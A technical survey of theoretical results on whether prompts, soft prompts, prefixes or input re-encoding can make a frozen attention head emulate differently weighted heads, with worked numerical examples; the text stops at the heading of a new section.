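# How far a prompt alone can reprogram a frozen attention head

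## The question and the ways a prompt can reach an attention head

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector of numbers. Attention heads carry information between tokens, while the rest of the network works on one token at a time. Three weight matrices determine what a head computes. Training normally sets these matrices once. Someone who later wants different behaviour can change the matrices, or leave them frozen and change the input. Prompting changes the input by adding material to steer how the network processes the user's own data, the content tokens.

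A small body of theoretical work examines whether changing only the prompt can make one frozen attention head, or a small frozen module of a few heads, compute what many differently weighted heads compute. Papers from 2023 to 2026 seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from what each paper allows as a prompt.

### What a head computes

Take $n$ tokens with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The head multiplies each vector by its three matrices and gets a query $q_i=W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vx_i$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score, and the scores of all pairs fill an $n\times n$ matrix. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at position $i$ is the average of the values under those weights. Apart from the choice of letters, this is the form that Petrov,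 Torr and Bibi (2023) use in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(\tfrac{T}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,q_i^\top k_j\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n}\exp\left(\tfrac{T}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,q_i^\top k_r\right)},\qquad t_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $T$ is the inverse temperature, which multiplies the scores before the softmax.

For concreteness, let the tokens be $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0,1)$ and $x_3=(1,1)$, and set $T/\sqrt{d_h}=1$. Head A has the identity matrix for both $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and its value is the first coordinate plus three times the second. Head B differs only in its key matrix, which doubles the first coordinate and deletes the second. For the query of token 3 the two heads give:

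| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (both heads) | 1 | 3 | 4 | |
| Head A, score | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Head A, weight | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Head B, score | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Head B, weight | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 2.53 |

Head A weights tokens 1 and 2 equally, while head B gives token 1 about 7.4 times the weight of token 2. This ratio is the query's relative attention to the two tokens, and much of the later argument depends on whether a prompt can change it. If the inverse temperature $T/\sqrt{d_h}$ rises from 1 to 5, head A puts 0.987 of its weight on token 3 and nearly copies that token's value. The copy is never exact, because an exponential is never zero and the other tokens always keep some weight.

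### Heads built for one algorithm

The heads that a frozen module would have to imitate come largely from *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper is about in-context learning, in which a network receives example pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and a new $x$ in its input and predicts the missing $y$ without changing its weights. The paper gives explicit weights that make a transformer run standard statistical algorithms on the examples.

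The basic building block in Bai and colleagues' construction is one step of gradient descent. Each token holds an example $x_j$ and its label $y_j$, the current estimate $w$ of the regression coefficients, a constant 1, and a flag that marks training examples. The query and key matrices of head $m$ give a training example the score $a_m w^\top x_j+b_m y_j+d_m$, where $a_m$, $b_m$ and $d_m$ are numbers stored in the query matrix. The flag pushes the score of the test token below zero. They replace the softmax with a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divide by the number of tokens. The value matrix returns $x_j$ times a constant that contains the step size $\eta$.

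Least squares needs two such heads per step because the derivative of the squared loss is the residual $z=w^\top x_j-y_j$, and one ReLU can represent only its positive or its negative part. Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,6)$, with $w=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. The residuals are $-1$ and $-4$, so the head for positive residuals outputs zero. The head for negative residuals halves their absolute values to get 0.5 and 2, multiplies these by the values 0.3 and 0.6, and divides the sum, 1.35, by the number of tokens, three. This gives 0.45, so $w$ becomes 1.45, the same as gradient descent computed by hand.

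Changing the step size to 0.2 requires changing the value matrix. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients with a strength $\lambda$, needs a third head whose score is 1 on every token and whose value is $-\eta\lambda w$, so $\lambda$ is set by the weights as well. With $\lambda=1$, this head would subtract 0.1 in the example and leave $w$ at 1.35. Logistic regression needs more heads because sums of ReLUs only approximate the derivative of its loss, and the upper bound on the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error $\varepsilon$.

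The weights fix the algorithm, and the predictor it produces changes with the examples. One set of weights handles every dataset that meets certain bounds on its size and conditioning. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term task-specific attention head for a head that carries the parameters of one task in its weights, and takes such heads, with the softmax restored, as targets for emulation.

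Bai and colleagues also built single transformers that choose among algorithms without any instruction. One runs ridge regression at $K$ different penalty strengths on part of the examples, compares the results on the rest, and uses a near-best one. Another checks whether the labels are all 0 or 1 and switches between logistic and linear regression. The behaviour of these frozen networks varies, but every option is already built into the weights, so the number of heads in the first grows in proportion to $K$. A prompt-programmed module would have to follow a description in the input to run algorithms that are not built into its weights.

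### The question stated formally

Write $F_\theta(p,X)$ for the output of a module with weights $\theta$ on prompt $p$ and content $X$, and $h(X)$ for the output of a target head. Fix a class $\mathcal H$ of target heads, a set $\mathcal X$ of allowed contents and an error $\varepsilon$. The question is whether

$$\exists\,\theta\;\;\forall\,h\in\mathcal H\;\;\exists\,p\;\;\forall\,X\in\mathcal X:\quad \|F_\theta(p,X)-h(X)\|\le\varepsilon .$$

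In words, there is one set of weights such that, for every target head, some prompt brings the module within $\varepsilon$ of the target on every allowed content. Reproducing a target in this sense is called emulation.

The claim is difficult only because of the order of its quantifiers. If "for every $h$" moves in front of "there is $\theta$", the claim becomes trivial for any module large enough to contain the target, because one can pick the target's own weights and leave the prompt empty. The order is not always easy to see in this literature's theorems. One result of Hu and colleagues is that for any continuous function $f$, there is a softmax layer that approximates $f(w^\top x-y)\,x$. The input supplies the coefficients $w$, but the layer is chosen after $f$, so it may be different for each $f$. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the distinction explicit in the conference version of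 the paper, where they call this the task-specific mode and reserve the name prompt-programmable mode for a single fixed module that serves the whole class.

The prompt must also be chosen before the content is known, because a prompt chosen afterwards can simply contain the answer. For example, adding one extra token, $(2.714,-2.714)$, makes head A from the table match head B on the three tokens shown. The extra token's score for token 3's query is 0 and its value is about $-5.43$, which lowers head A's output from 3.15 to 2.53. But if $x_2$ becomes $(0,2)$ and the extra token stays the same, head A outputs 3.85 and head B outputs 2.72. Emulation requires one prompt per target that works on unseen content.

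The formula permits a weaker kind of dependence, in which the weights may depend on $\varepsilon$, on $\mathcal H$ and on the length of the input, all of which stand outside the first quantifier. *DeepThink* (2026), a paper on recurrent language models, notes that the emulator in prompt-programmed attention is fixed only after the function class, the accuracy and a budget for the length of compositions have been specified. The length budget matters for work such as *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, in which one fixed transformer runs several subprograms in sequence. Similarly, a corollary in the 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues fixes the error and a finite library of algorithms before asserting that a module exists. That is still a substantive claim, though weaker than the claim that a single module works for all accuracies and all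 libraries.

Emulation can be exact ($\varepsilon=0$) or approximate. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives an exact result in which one transformer, fixed before the target is chosen, reproduces every neural network in a restricted class by generating tokens one after another. The class contains networks whose weight matrices are built from rank-one pieces in a prescribed set, and the sum of the ranks of the target's matrices bounds the number of prompt tokens. Exactness is harder with softmax because a softmax head cannot give an irrelevant token a weight of zero, whereas a ReLU head can. The least-squares steps of Bai and colleagues are exact because ReLU allows zero weights, and the error in their final prediction comes only from stopping after finitely many steps.

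The number of possible prompts sets another limit. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows at most $V^m$ prompts of length $m$, as Petrov and colleagues point out, so a frozen model can show at most $V^m$ different behaviours under such prompts. Target heads with real-valued weights form a continuum, so text prompts of bounded length cannot emulate all of them exactly, whatever the frozen weights are. This argument does not rule out approximating every target to within $\varepsilon$ if some finite set of targets comes within $\varepsilon$ of all the others.

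### Five ways in

In this literature, "prompt" refers to at least five different interventions. Three add positions to the sequence, and the other two alter the content tokens.

A hard prompt is a string of tokens from the model's vocabulary, placed before the content. Anyone with text access can use one, including a person typing into a chat window.

A soft prompt puts freely chosen vectors where the embeddings of prompt tokens would go. These vectors need not correspond to any word, so in principle the number of possible token sequences no longer limits the number of prompts. Petrov and colleagues measured part of this difference on LLaMA-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Trying every token as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 distinct completions, while a non-exhaustive search over a single free vector gave at least 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences. Using a soft prompt requires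 embedding access, meaning an interface that accepts vectors in place of words. Finding a good one usually also requires access to gradients, because the standard method trains the vectors by gradient descent through the frozen model.

A prefix, as in prefix-tuning, also adds positions before the content, but the vectors at those positions can be chosen freely at every layer of the network. In practice this requires access to the weights, or a provider that lets customers write into the internal layers. Petrov and colleagues rank hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes from weakest to strongest. Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, and every soft prompt is also a prefix whose deeper vectors equal what the model would have computed anyway, but the reverse is not true in either case. A single attention layer has no deeper vectors to choose, so soft prompts and prefixes are equivalent there.

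Set-ups vary even within one category. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) studies a single frozen head with a trainable prompt matrix joined to the input, but masks the prompt out of the keys. The prompt vectors then act only as queries on the content, so unlike the extra token in the example above, they cannot change the outputs at the content positions.

Appended coordinates make every content token longer. Hu and colleagues flatten the target's three matrices into one long vector $w$ and attach it to each token, along with a copy of $w$ multiplied by a position-dependent number and a code for the position. If the target's matrices are all $2\times2$, then $w$ has 12 entries, and in a three-token input each two-number token grows to 29 numbers. The user's data remains unchanged within the longer token. An ordinary model's weight matrices have no columns for the extra numbers,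 so this route requires either building a wide enough module or finding unused coordinates in an existing one. It also requires control over the vector of every content token, which text access does not provide.

Re-encoding passes each content token through a linear map $M$ chosen for the target, so that the frozen module receives $Mx_j$ instead of $x_j$. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) similarly puts the description of the target into the input embedding and keeps all internal parameters fixed. If $M$ multiplies the first coordinate by $\sqrt2$ and deletes the second, head A's scores become identical to head B's on every possible content, but its values become wrong because they included the deleted coordinate. A map into a larger space can keep separate copies for the scores and the values, and the paper's explicit constructions do need a sufficiently large embedding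 dimension. Re-encoding requires replacing the embedding layer, so it is available only to someone who has the weights or can control the embeddings of the user's tokens as well as the added ones. One could fairly object that $M$ is effectively a weight matrix.

Researchers take three positions on these options. Hu and colleagues argue that a prompt can program a fixed attention module to emulate any head in a broad class if the input contains that head's parameters. Petrov and colleagues argue that extra tokens can only bias a frozen head, because they don't change its relative attention over the content. Liu and colleagues argue that almost any weights, including random ones, will work if re-encoding the input is allowed. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) makes a related claim for soft prompts on a single softmax layer whose weights meet a mild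 rank condition.

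## The case that a prompt can program a fixed attention module

The argument for programmability rests on a construction by Hu and colleagues. They specify the weights of a two-layer attention module, give a recipe that turns any target head into an input for it, and bound the difference between the module's output and the target's. The target head's weights sit in the input next to the content tokens, just as a stored-program computer keeps its program in memory next to the data and so can run new programs without new wiring.

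This two-layer module belongs to the prompt-programmable mode. The task-specific mode, with its separate softmax layer for each algorithm, supplies algorithms for the module to emulate. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, kept the two modes less clearly apart. Its abstract extended the emulation guarantee to a single-head layer with longer prompts, whereas the conference abstract drops that sentence and claims a single-head layer only for the task-specific mode. (Whether one head can do more depends on where the prompt enters.)

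### A layer for each algorithm

The task-specific mode uses a template for processing one training example $(x,y)$:

$$f(w^\top x-y)\,x .$$

The vector $w$ holds the current regression coefficients, so $r=w^\top x-y$ is the residual. The template passes the residual through a function $f$ and multiplies $x$ by the result. Many methods for fitting a linear model differ only in $f$.

A softmax head cannot compute an arbitrary $f$ directly, so Hu and colleagues give it a lookup table. They choose grid points $L_0,\dots,L_P$ that cover the possible residuals. A linear map in front of the head makes $P+1$ copies of each example, one for each grid point. Copy $j$ of example $i$ contains $2L_jx_i$, $2L_jy_i$ and $-L_j^2$, which go into the score, and the ready-made answer $f(L_j)x_i$, which is the value. The query contains $w$ and some constants, and the score works out to

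$$2L_j(w^\top x_i-y_i)-L_j^2=r_i^2-(r_i-L_j)^2 .$$

The term $r_i^2$ is the same for every copy of example $i$, so the copy whose grid point lies nearest to the residual gets the most weight. Adding a large constant only for copies of the query's own example keeps the other examples out of the average. At a high inverse temperature, the head therefore returns roughly $f(L_j)x_i$ for the nearest $L_j$, which is close to $f(r_i)x_i$ on a fine enough grid.

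The table of values $f(L_0),\dots,f(L_P)$ is part of the frozen linear map, which is why a new $f$ needs a new layer.

The August 2025 theorem covers every continuous $f$, while the conference abstract requires $f$ to be continuously differentiable. The earlier proof uses only that a continuous function changes little between neighbouring points of a fine grid. The differentiability requirement excludes a few useful cases, such as the derivative of the Huber loss, which equals the residual up to a threshold and stays constant beyond it. It does not exclude squared or logistic loss.

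Setting $f(r)=-\eta\,\ell'(r)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size, gives gradient descent. The layer then outputs each example's contribution to the step, and adding their average to $w$ completes the update. For the earlier examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,6)$, with $w=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and squared loss $\ell(r)=r^2/2$, the contributions are 0.1 and 0.8. Their average is 0.45, which moves $w$ to 1.45, as before. Bai and colleagues needed two ReLU heads for the same step. One softmax head is enough because a lookup table can hold both positive and negative values.

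Linear regression takes more steps. The least-squares coefficient for these two examples is 2.8, and each step with $\eta=0.1$ multiplies the remaining distance by 0.75. Starting from $w=1$, $w$ is about 2.70 after ten steps and about 2.79 after twenty. If the loss is convex and smooth, the step size is not too large, and each emulated step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the result after $t$ steps lies within $t\varepsilon$ of exact gradient descent.

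The theorem in the 2025 version is about a single-layer attention network that outputs the regression solution, but its proof uses these repeated steps. Each step needs another pass through the layer, with the new $w$ written back into every token, so the proof supports one layer for one gradient step and a stack or loop of layers for regression. The proof also uses a convergence rate for strongly convex losses, under which the squared distance to the solution shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the loss. Least squares is strongly convex only when the examples span every direction of the coefficient space. A module with a fixed number of steps therefore needs some limit on how badly conditioned the data can be.

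Ridge regression adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the loss strongly convex, which removes the problem of missing directions. However, the template has no term for the penalty, and the 2025 proof only refers back to the gradient-descent result. A textbook method fills this gap by adding $d$ artificial examples to the $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Each has $y=0$ and an $x$ with $\sqrt{n\lambda}$ in a different coordinate and zero elsewhere. The squared loss on these examples is exactly the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the data above gain the example $(\sqrt2,0)$. If the sum is still divided by the original two, the first step ends at 1.35, which is the correct ridge step. This method encodes the penalty strength in the data, whereas Bai and colleagues' third head encoded it in the weights.

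### Turning a head into data

The prompt-programmable mode starts from an arbitrary target head, whose flattened matrices form a vector that Hu and colleagues again call $w$. For heads A and B from the earlier table, whose values are single numbers, the vectors are

$$w_A=(1,0,0,1\;|\;1,0,0,1\;|\;1,3),\qquad w_B=(2,0,0,0\;|\;1,0,0,1\;|\;1,3).$$

The first four numbers are the key matrix, the next four are the query matrix, and the last two are the value matrix. Reprogramming the module from A to B means changing two numbers in the input.

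The result is nontrivial even though the prompt contains all of the target's weights, because a frozen layer cannot directly apply a matrix that arrives as data. Its matrices multiply the input by fixed numbers, but each coordinate of a target's key is now a product of two inputs, a row of $W_K$ and a content token. An attention head does multiply inputs with each other in one place, the dot product of a query and a key. However, that product goes into the exponent of the softmax, and the head outputs an average of values instead of the product itself. Most of the construction is needed to recover the product from this output.

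The full input for $n$ content tokens is

$$X_p=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ W\\ I_n\end{bmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}0\cdot w&1\cdot w&\cdots&(n-1)\,w\\ w&w&\cdots&w\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each column is one token with its appended coordinates. The multiplier of the first copy of $w$ is the token's position, counted from zero. The position code is the column of the identity matrix with a 1 at the token's position, which lets a frozen matrix assign a different stored number to each position.

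### The first layer: reading a product off a grid

Suppose the module needs $s_i=k_j^\top x_i$, the $j$-th coordinate of the target's key for token $i$, where $k_j$ is a row of $W_K$. A head in the first layer treats the positions of the sequence as points on a number line. For the position that represents grid point $L_m$, the frozen weights produce a key from $m\,k_j$ and the number $m(L_m+L_0)$. The query of token $i$ is its data $x_i$ followed by a 1. With grid spacing $\Delta$ and inverse temperature $\beta$, the score is

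$$\beta\left(2m\,k_j^\top x_i-m(L_m+L_0)\right)=-\frac{\beta}{\Delta}(s_i-L_m)^2+c_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the same at every position and therefore cancels in the softmax. The weight is largest at the grid points nearest to $s_i$. If the value at each position is the grid point itself, the head outputs a number close to $s_i$.

This also explains why the input needs two copies of $w$. Keys at different positions need different multiples of $k_j$, and a frozen matrix that acts the same way on every token cannot produce them from identical copies. The position-dependent copy supplies the multiples $0,1,2,\dots$, and the plain copy, multiplied by a constant stored in the head, shifts all of these multiples to another part of the grid.

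In this layer the content affects only the queries, because the frozen key and value matrices multiply the content coordinates by zero. The other tokens therefore only hold grid points. No information passes between content tokens until the second layer.

A sequence of $n$ tokens has only $n$ positions, which is too few for a fine grid. Hu and colleagues therefore divide the grid among $H$ heads. Each head covers $n-2$ grid points, and its first and last positions represent the neighbouring points on either side but have the value zero. Take six tokens, two heads, a spacing of 0.1 and $\beta=100$. For a true product of $s=0.37$, the heads give:

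| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, grid point | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Head 1, value | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Head 1, weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Head 2, grid point | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Head 2, value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Head 2, weight | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

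Head 1 outputs 0.005 and head 2 outputs 0.393, for a total of 0.398. The product lies at the boundary between the two heads' ranges, so each head has one of the two nearest grid points and a zero in place of the other. Because both heads give these points the same weights, their sum is the average that one large head would have produced. When a product lies well inside one head's range, every other head puts nearly all its weight on a zero and adds almost nothing to the total.

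One such group of $H$ heads recovers one coordinate. The target has $d_h$ coordinates in each of its keys, queries and values, so the first layer needs $3d_hH$ heads. The value matrices of each group write to a different output coordinate, so at each position the layer outputs an approximate key $k_i'$, query $q_i'$ and value $v_i'$.

Two errors enter at this point. Write $[a,b]$ for the interval that the grid covers and $\rho$ for the combined leakage of the heads, meaning softmax weight that ends up on the wrong grid points. The bound for one coordinate is

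$$|\text{output}-s_i|\;\le\;\underbrace{\max(|a|,|b|)\,\rho}_{\text{finite temperature}}+\underbrace{\frac{b-a}{(n-2)H}}_{\text{grid spacing}} .$$

The second term is $\Delta$, the distance between neighbouring grid points. The first shrinks quickly as $\beta$ grows. In each head, the scores of all positions except the two nearest grid points are at least $\beta\Delta$ below the highest score, so those positions together receive at most $(n-2)e^{-\beta\Delta}$ of the head's weight. All $H$ heads put some weight on such positions, so the amount allowed per head has to shrink as $H$ grows.

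In the example, nearly all of the 0.028 error comes from the grid. With $\beta=1$, the same two heads would output a total of 0.50. Head 1, which should contribute almost nothing, would put over half its weight on grid points with nonzero values. A finer grid requires a larger $\beta$, because halving $\Delta$ also halves the gap in scores, and $\beta$ has to double to restore it.

Hu and colleagues also prove a variant that avoids dividing up the grid. It stacks one row from each of the target's matrices under each content token, which requires the target to have as many rows as there are tokens. A map in front of each head stretches the sequence to $P+1$ positions and copies the relevant row of the target to all of them. One head then holds an entire grid, and $3n$ heads are enough for the first layer. If $B$ bounds the entries of the data and of the target's matrices, the error per coordinate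 is at most

$$\Delta+2dB^2P\,e^{-\frac34\beta\Delta^2},$$

which again has one term for the grid and one for the temperature. The gain in heads comes at the price of a stronger map. A head's own query, key and value matrices act on each token separately and cannot lengthen a sequence or copy a row from one position to another.

### The second layer: reproducing the target's softmax

The second layer has a single head. Its frozen matrices, which contain only zeros and ones, select the recovered keys, queries and values, and the head applies the ordinary attention formula to them. If the first layer made no errors, the output would exactly match the target's.

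The second head must not sharpen its softmax, because it has to reproduce whatever average the target computes, including a nearly even split such as head B's weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. A high inverse temperature is useful in the first layer, where the head has to single out grid points.

Errors from the first layer reach the output by two routes. Let every recovered coordinate be off by at most $\varepsilon_0\le1$, and let $B$ now bound the entries of the exact keys, queries and values. An error in the values is harmless, since a weighted average of errors no larger than $\varepsilon_0$ is itself no larger than $\varepsilon_0$. Errors in the keys and queries change the scores. Each score is a sum of $d_h$ products, so it can move by at most

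$$\eta_0=d_h\,\varepsilon_0\,(2B+1).$$

The softmax turns this additive error into a multiplicative one. If two scores each move by 0.01 in opposite directions, the ratio of their weights changes by about 2 percent. No single weight changes by more than $\varepsilon_1=2(e^{\eta_0}-1)$, and since there are $n$ weights and no value exceeds $B$, the total error satisfies

$$\|\text{module}-\text{target}\|_\infty\;\le\;\varepsilon_0+nB\varepsilon_1 .$$

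The 2025 proof has this final bound but omits the factor $d_h$ from the change in the scores, as if a dot product had only one term. With the factor restored, the grid must be finer by roughly $d_h$. The omission does not invalidate the theorem, because $\varepsilon_0$ can be arbitrarily small and the right-hand side shrinks to zero with it, although a smaller $\varepsilon_0$ requires more heads, width and precision.

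### One module, many targets

As printed, the 2025 theorem introduces the target head before the module, so it claims only that each target has some module that works, which is trivial. The construction proves a stronger claim, because its frozen weights depend on the sizes $n$, $d$ and $d_h$, on the interval that the grid covers, and on $H$ and $\beta$, but not on any entry of the target's matrices. One module therefore handles every target of a given size whose weights stay below some bound, on all bounded content. The conference abstract states this stronger claim.

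The module fixes the length of the content, among other things. Its matrices have one column for each position code, and the positions serve as the grid, so a module built for 20 tokens cannot accept 21 without changes to its weights.

The result for finite libraries follows easily. Given a finite set of algorithms that single attention layers can approximate, and an error $\varepsilon$, each algorithm has a head that approximates it to within $\varepsilon/2$. Because there are finitely many heads, their weights have a common bound. One grid therefore covers all of them, and a module built on that grid can emulate each head to within another $\varepsilon/2$. Changing the algorithm then means replacing one $w$ with another. The argument uses finiteness only to get the common bound, so it also works for an infinite family with bounded weights.

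The library can include only what one attention layer can approximate. A gradient step fits the template, but a full regression solved in many steps would require running the module many times.

The theorem is harder to apply when the library contains algorithms from the residual template. In the 2025 proof of the template, the head's matrices contain only zeros and ones and are the same for every $f$. All the information about $f$ is in the linear map that makes the copies. Flattening the head's matrices therefore gives the same $w$ for squared loss and logistic loss, so $w$ alone cannot determine which one the module should use. The module would work if the content were already expanded with the right table of values, but that requires re-encoding the content for each target, not just attaching a description to otherwise unchanged data. The theorem applies most clearly to targets such as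 A and B, whose own matrices differ.

### Programs larger than one head

The first layer is also useful without the second. It multiplies the content by a matrix supplied in the input, and Hu and colleagues note that attention could replace selected linear layers elsewhere in a network in this way. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so a natural extension is to write a whole network into the prompt.

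*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* does this with a different encoding. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices $uv^\top$, each of which sends $x$ to $u\,(v^\top x)$. This resembles attention, where a dot product determines how much of a stored vector to add. The prompt tokens describe the rank-one matrices, and the transformer's generated tokens carry the intermediate results of what the paper calls a virtual neural network.

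The prompt and token sizes are modest. For data in $d$ dimensions, each token has $4d+8$ coordinates, and running an $L$-layer network on $N$ data tokens takes at least $NL$ generated tokens. A network with three full-rank $10\times10$ layers would need at most 30 prompt tokens of 48 numbers each, and at least 15 generated tokens to process five data points. If the matrices had rank 2, six prompt tokens would be enough. Since large enough neural networks can approximate any smooth function, so can this fixed transformer, and greater accuracy requires a longer prompt instead of a larger model.

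The exact result covers only a restricted class of networks, but the description occupies its own tokens and leaves the content tokens unchanged, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a prompt. However, the transformer must run once for every generated token, whereas Hu and colleagues' module runs only once.

*Theoretical Foundations of Prompt Engineering* (2025) examines which functions one fixed transformer can reach when only the prompt varies, and in particular whether they are dense in $C(K)$, the set of continuous functions on a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs. Density means that for every function in $C(K)$ and every positive error, some prompt brings the transformer within that error of the function. This is a demanding requirement because the weights must be fixed before the error is chosen. In Hu and colleagues' construction, a smaller error requires more heads,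 and therefore a new module. A fixed transformer would have to gain the extra accuracy from longer or more precise prompts.

The paper's construction splits the work among the parts of an ordinary transformer. Attention retrieves the relevant fragment of the program from the prompt. The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, then does arithmetic with the fragment, and successive layers chain these operations into a longer computation. The fixed weights therefore contain a general procedure for fetching and executing operations, and the prompt contains the operations themselves. Attention has a much smaller role here than in Hu and colleagues' construction, since it only has to retrieve the fragments and need not do the arithmetic as well. The paper proves that suitable weights exist but makes no empirical claim about pretrained models.

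If prompts are programs, it should be possible to build long ones from short ones. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* proves that this is possible for frozen softmax transformers. It first shows that a fixed transformer can approximate a broad class of continuous sequence-to-sequence functions by emulating the computation that the prompt specifies. It then proves that prompts for simple subprograms let the same transformer execute their composition, in one pass or several. Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Universality, Composition Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation All In-Context*, describe the composite prompt as a concatenation of the subprograms' prompts.

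Composition puts a strain on the error bounds. Suppose each subprogram runs with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and can magnify an error in its input by a factor of up to $\Lambda$. After $m$ subprograms the error can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1+\Lambda+\Lambda^2+\dots+\Lambda^{m-1}).$$

With $\Lambda=1$ this is $m\varepsilon$, the same slow growth as for repeated gradient steps on a convex loss. With $\Lambda=2$, ten subprograms multiply the error by 1,023. To guarantee a final accuracy, a designer therefore has to know the maximum program length before choosing the weights, which is the limit that *DeepThink* points out. In research on trained networks, "compositional generalization" usually refers to whether a model can combine skills that it learned separately, but these theorems concern an interpreter with suitable weights and do not show that training finds such weights.

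Loops remove the limit on length. An early example is *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), which feeds a transformer's output back in as its next input. The input holds a list of instructions and a memory for data, and each pass executes one instruction. The design builds on SUBLEQ, a computer with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is not positive. The paper's more flexible version, FLEQ, replaces subtraction with a function chosen from a fixed set. The transformer's fixed weights implement these functions, along with fetching, writing and jumping. The program in the input specifies which function to call, on which data, and where to continue. Earlier work had shown that transformers can simulate Turing machines, but those proofs gave little guidance on how to make a transformer carry out a particular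 algorithm.

Qiu, Xu, Bao and Tong proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (ICLR 2025) that prompting is Turing complete. They showed that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, using a finite prompt for each function that works on all inputs. The prompt encodes a program for a simple two-tape machine, and the transformer simulates the machine by generating tokens that record its steps. The weights can be chosen without knowing the class of target functions or the length of the content in advance.

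Their prompts are also hard prompts. The counting argument about finite vocabularies does not rule out their result, because the theorem lets the prompt be as long as the program requires and does not limit the number of generated tokens. Also, every computable function can be written as a finite program, whereas not every head with arbitrary real-valued weights can.

Turing completeness is the broadest of these results, but it supports the claim about a single attention module only indirectly, because it relies on a complete transformer, with feed-forward layers and with generated tokens as working memory. It does show that freezing the weights does not in itself prevent a prompt from programming the model, provided that someone has chosen those weights to act as an interpreter.

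## The case that extra tokens can only bias a frozen head

Someone prompting an existing model cannot choose its weights, and usually can only add positions in front of the content. Petrov and colleagues show in a few lines of algebra exactly what those positions can do to a single attention head.

### The prefix formula

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that token $i$'s query gives to content token $j$. Without a prefix, token $j$ gets the weight $e^{s_{ij}}/C_i$, where $C_i$ is the sum of these exponentials over the content. A prefix leaves the content scores as they were, but its own vectors also have scores, and their exponentials add up to some positive number $P_i$. Every content weight now has the denominator $C_i+P_i$, so all of them shrink by the same factor. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, the new output is

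$$t_i'=(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i+\alpha_i\,b_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{P_i}{C_i+P_i}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the old output and $b_i$ is the average of the prefix's values, weighted by how query $i$ divides its attention within the prefix. The ratio of attention on content token $j$ to attention on content token $k$ is $e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$ with or without the prefix, because the denominator cancels.

For example, the extra token $(2.714,-2.714)$ from the first section had a score of 0, so $P=1$. With $C\approx12.83$, the formula gives $\alpha\approx0.072$. Head A's output is then $0.928\times3.15-0.072\times5.43=2.53$, the same as head B's. But tokens 1 and 2 still have equal weights in head A, now 0.197 each, while their weights in head B are unequal. On that one content, the outputs matched only because the extra token's value made up the difference.

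With a prefix of one vector, $b_i$ is the same for every query, so the prefix pulls all outputs towards a single point. A longer prefix gives different queries different $b_i$, but these stay within the span of the prefix's values, which has at most as many dimensions as the prefix has vectors. Trained prefixes may use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 on emotion classification and found that in the first layer, attention within the prefix barely varied with the input, so the ten vectors acted almost like a single vector. In the third layer, however, attention to three of the ten positions varied considerably. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, found that longer prefixes helped only up to about 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text.

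The derivation assumes that the prefix does not alter the content vectors entering the head. This is safe in the first layer, but in deeper layers those vectors have already passed through other heads with their own prefixes. Absolute position codes can also break the assumption, because adding ten vectors in front shifts every content token ten places and changes its vector. The derivation avoids this by putting the prefix at position 0. Position codes that depend only on the distance between tokens don't cause this problem, and neither does a causal mask, which hides later tokens. The formula also holds for vectors placed after the content if someone sets them directly at every layer. A soft prompt after the content is different, because the network computes the prompt's vectors in deeper layers partly from the content.

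Petrov and colleagues checked the formula on a first-layer head of LLaMA. After they rescaled the content weights to add up to one, the attention with a prefix matched the attention without it. The formula is an identity, so the match confirms that the assumptions fit a real model's first layer.

### Targets that no prefix can reach

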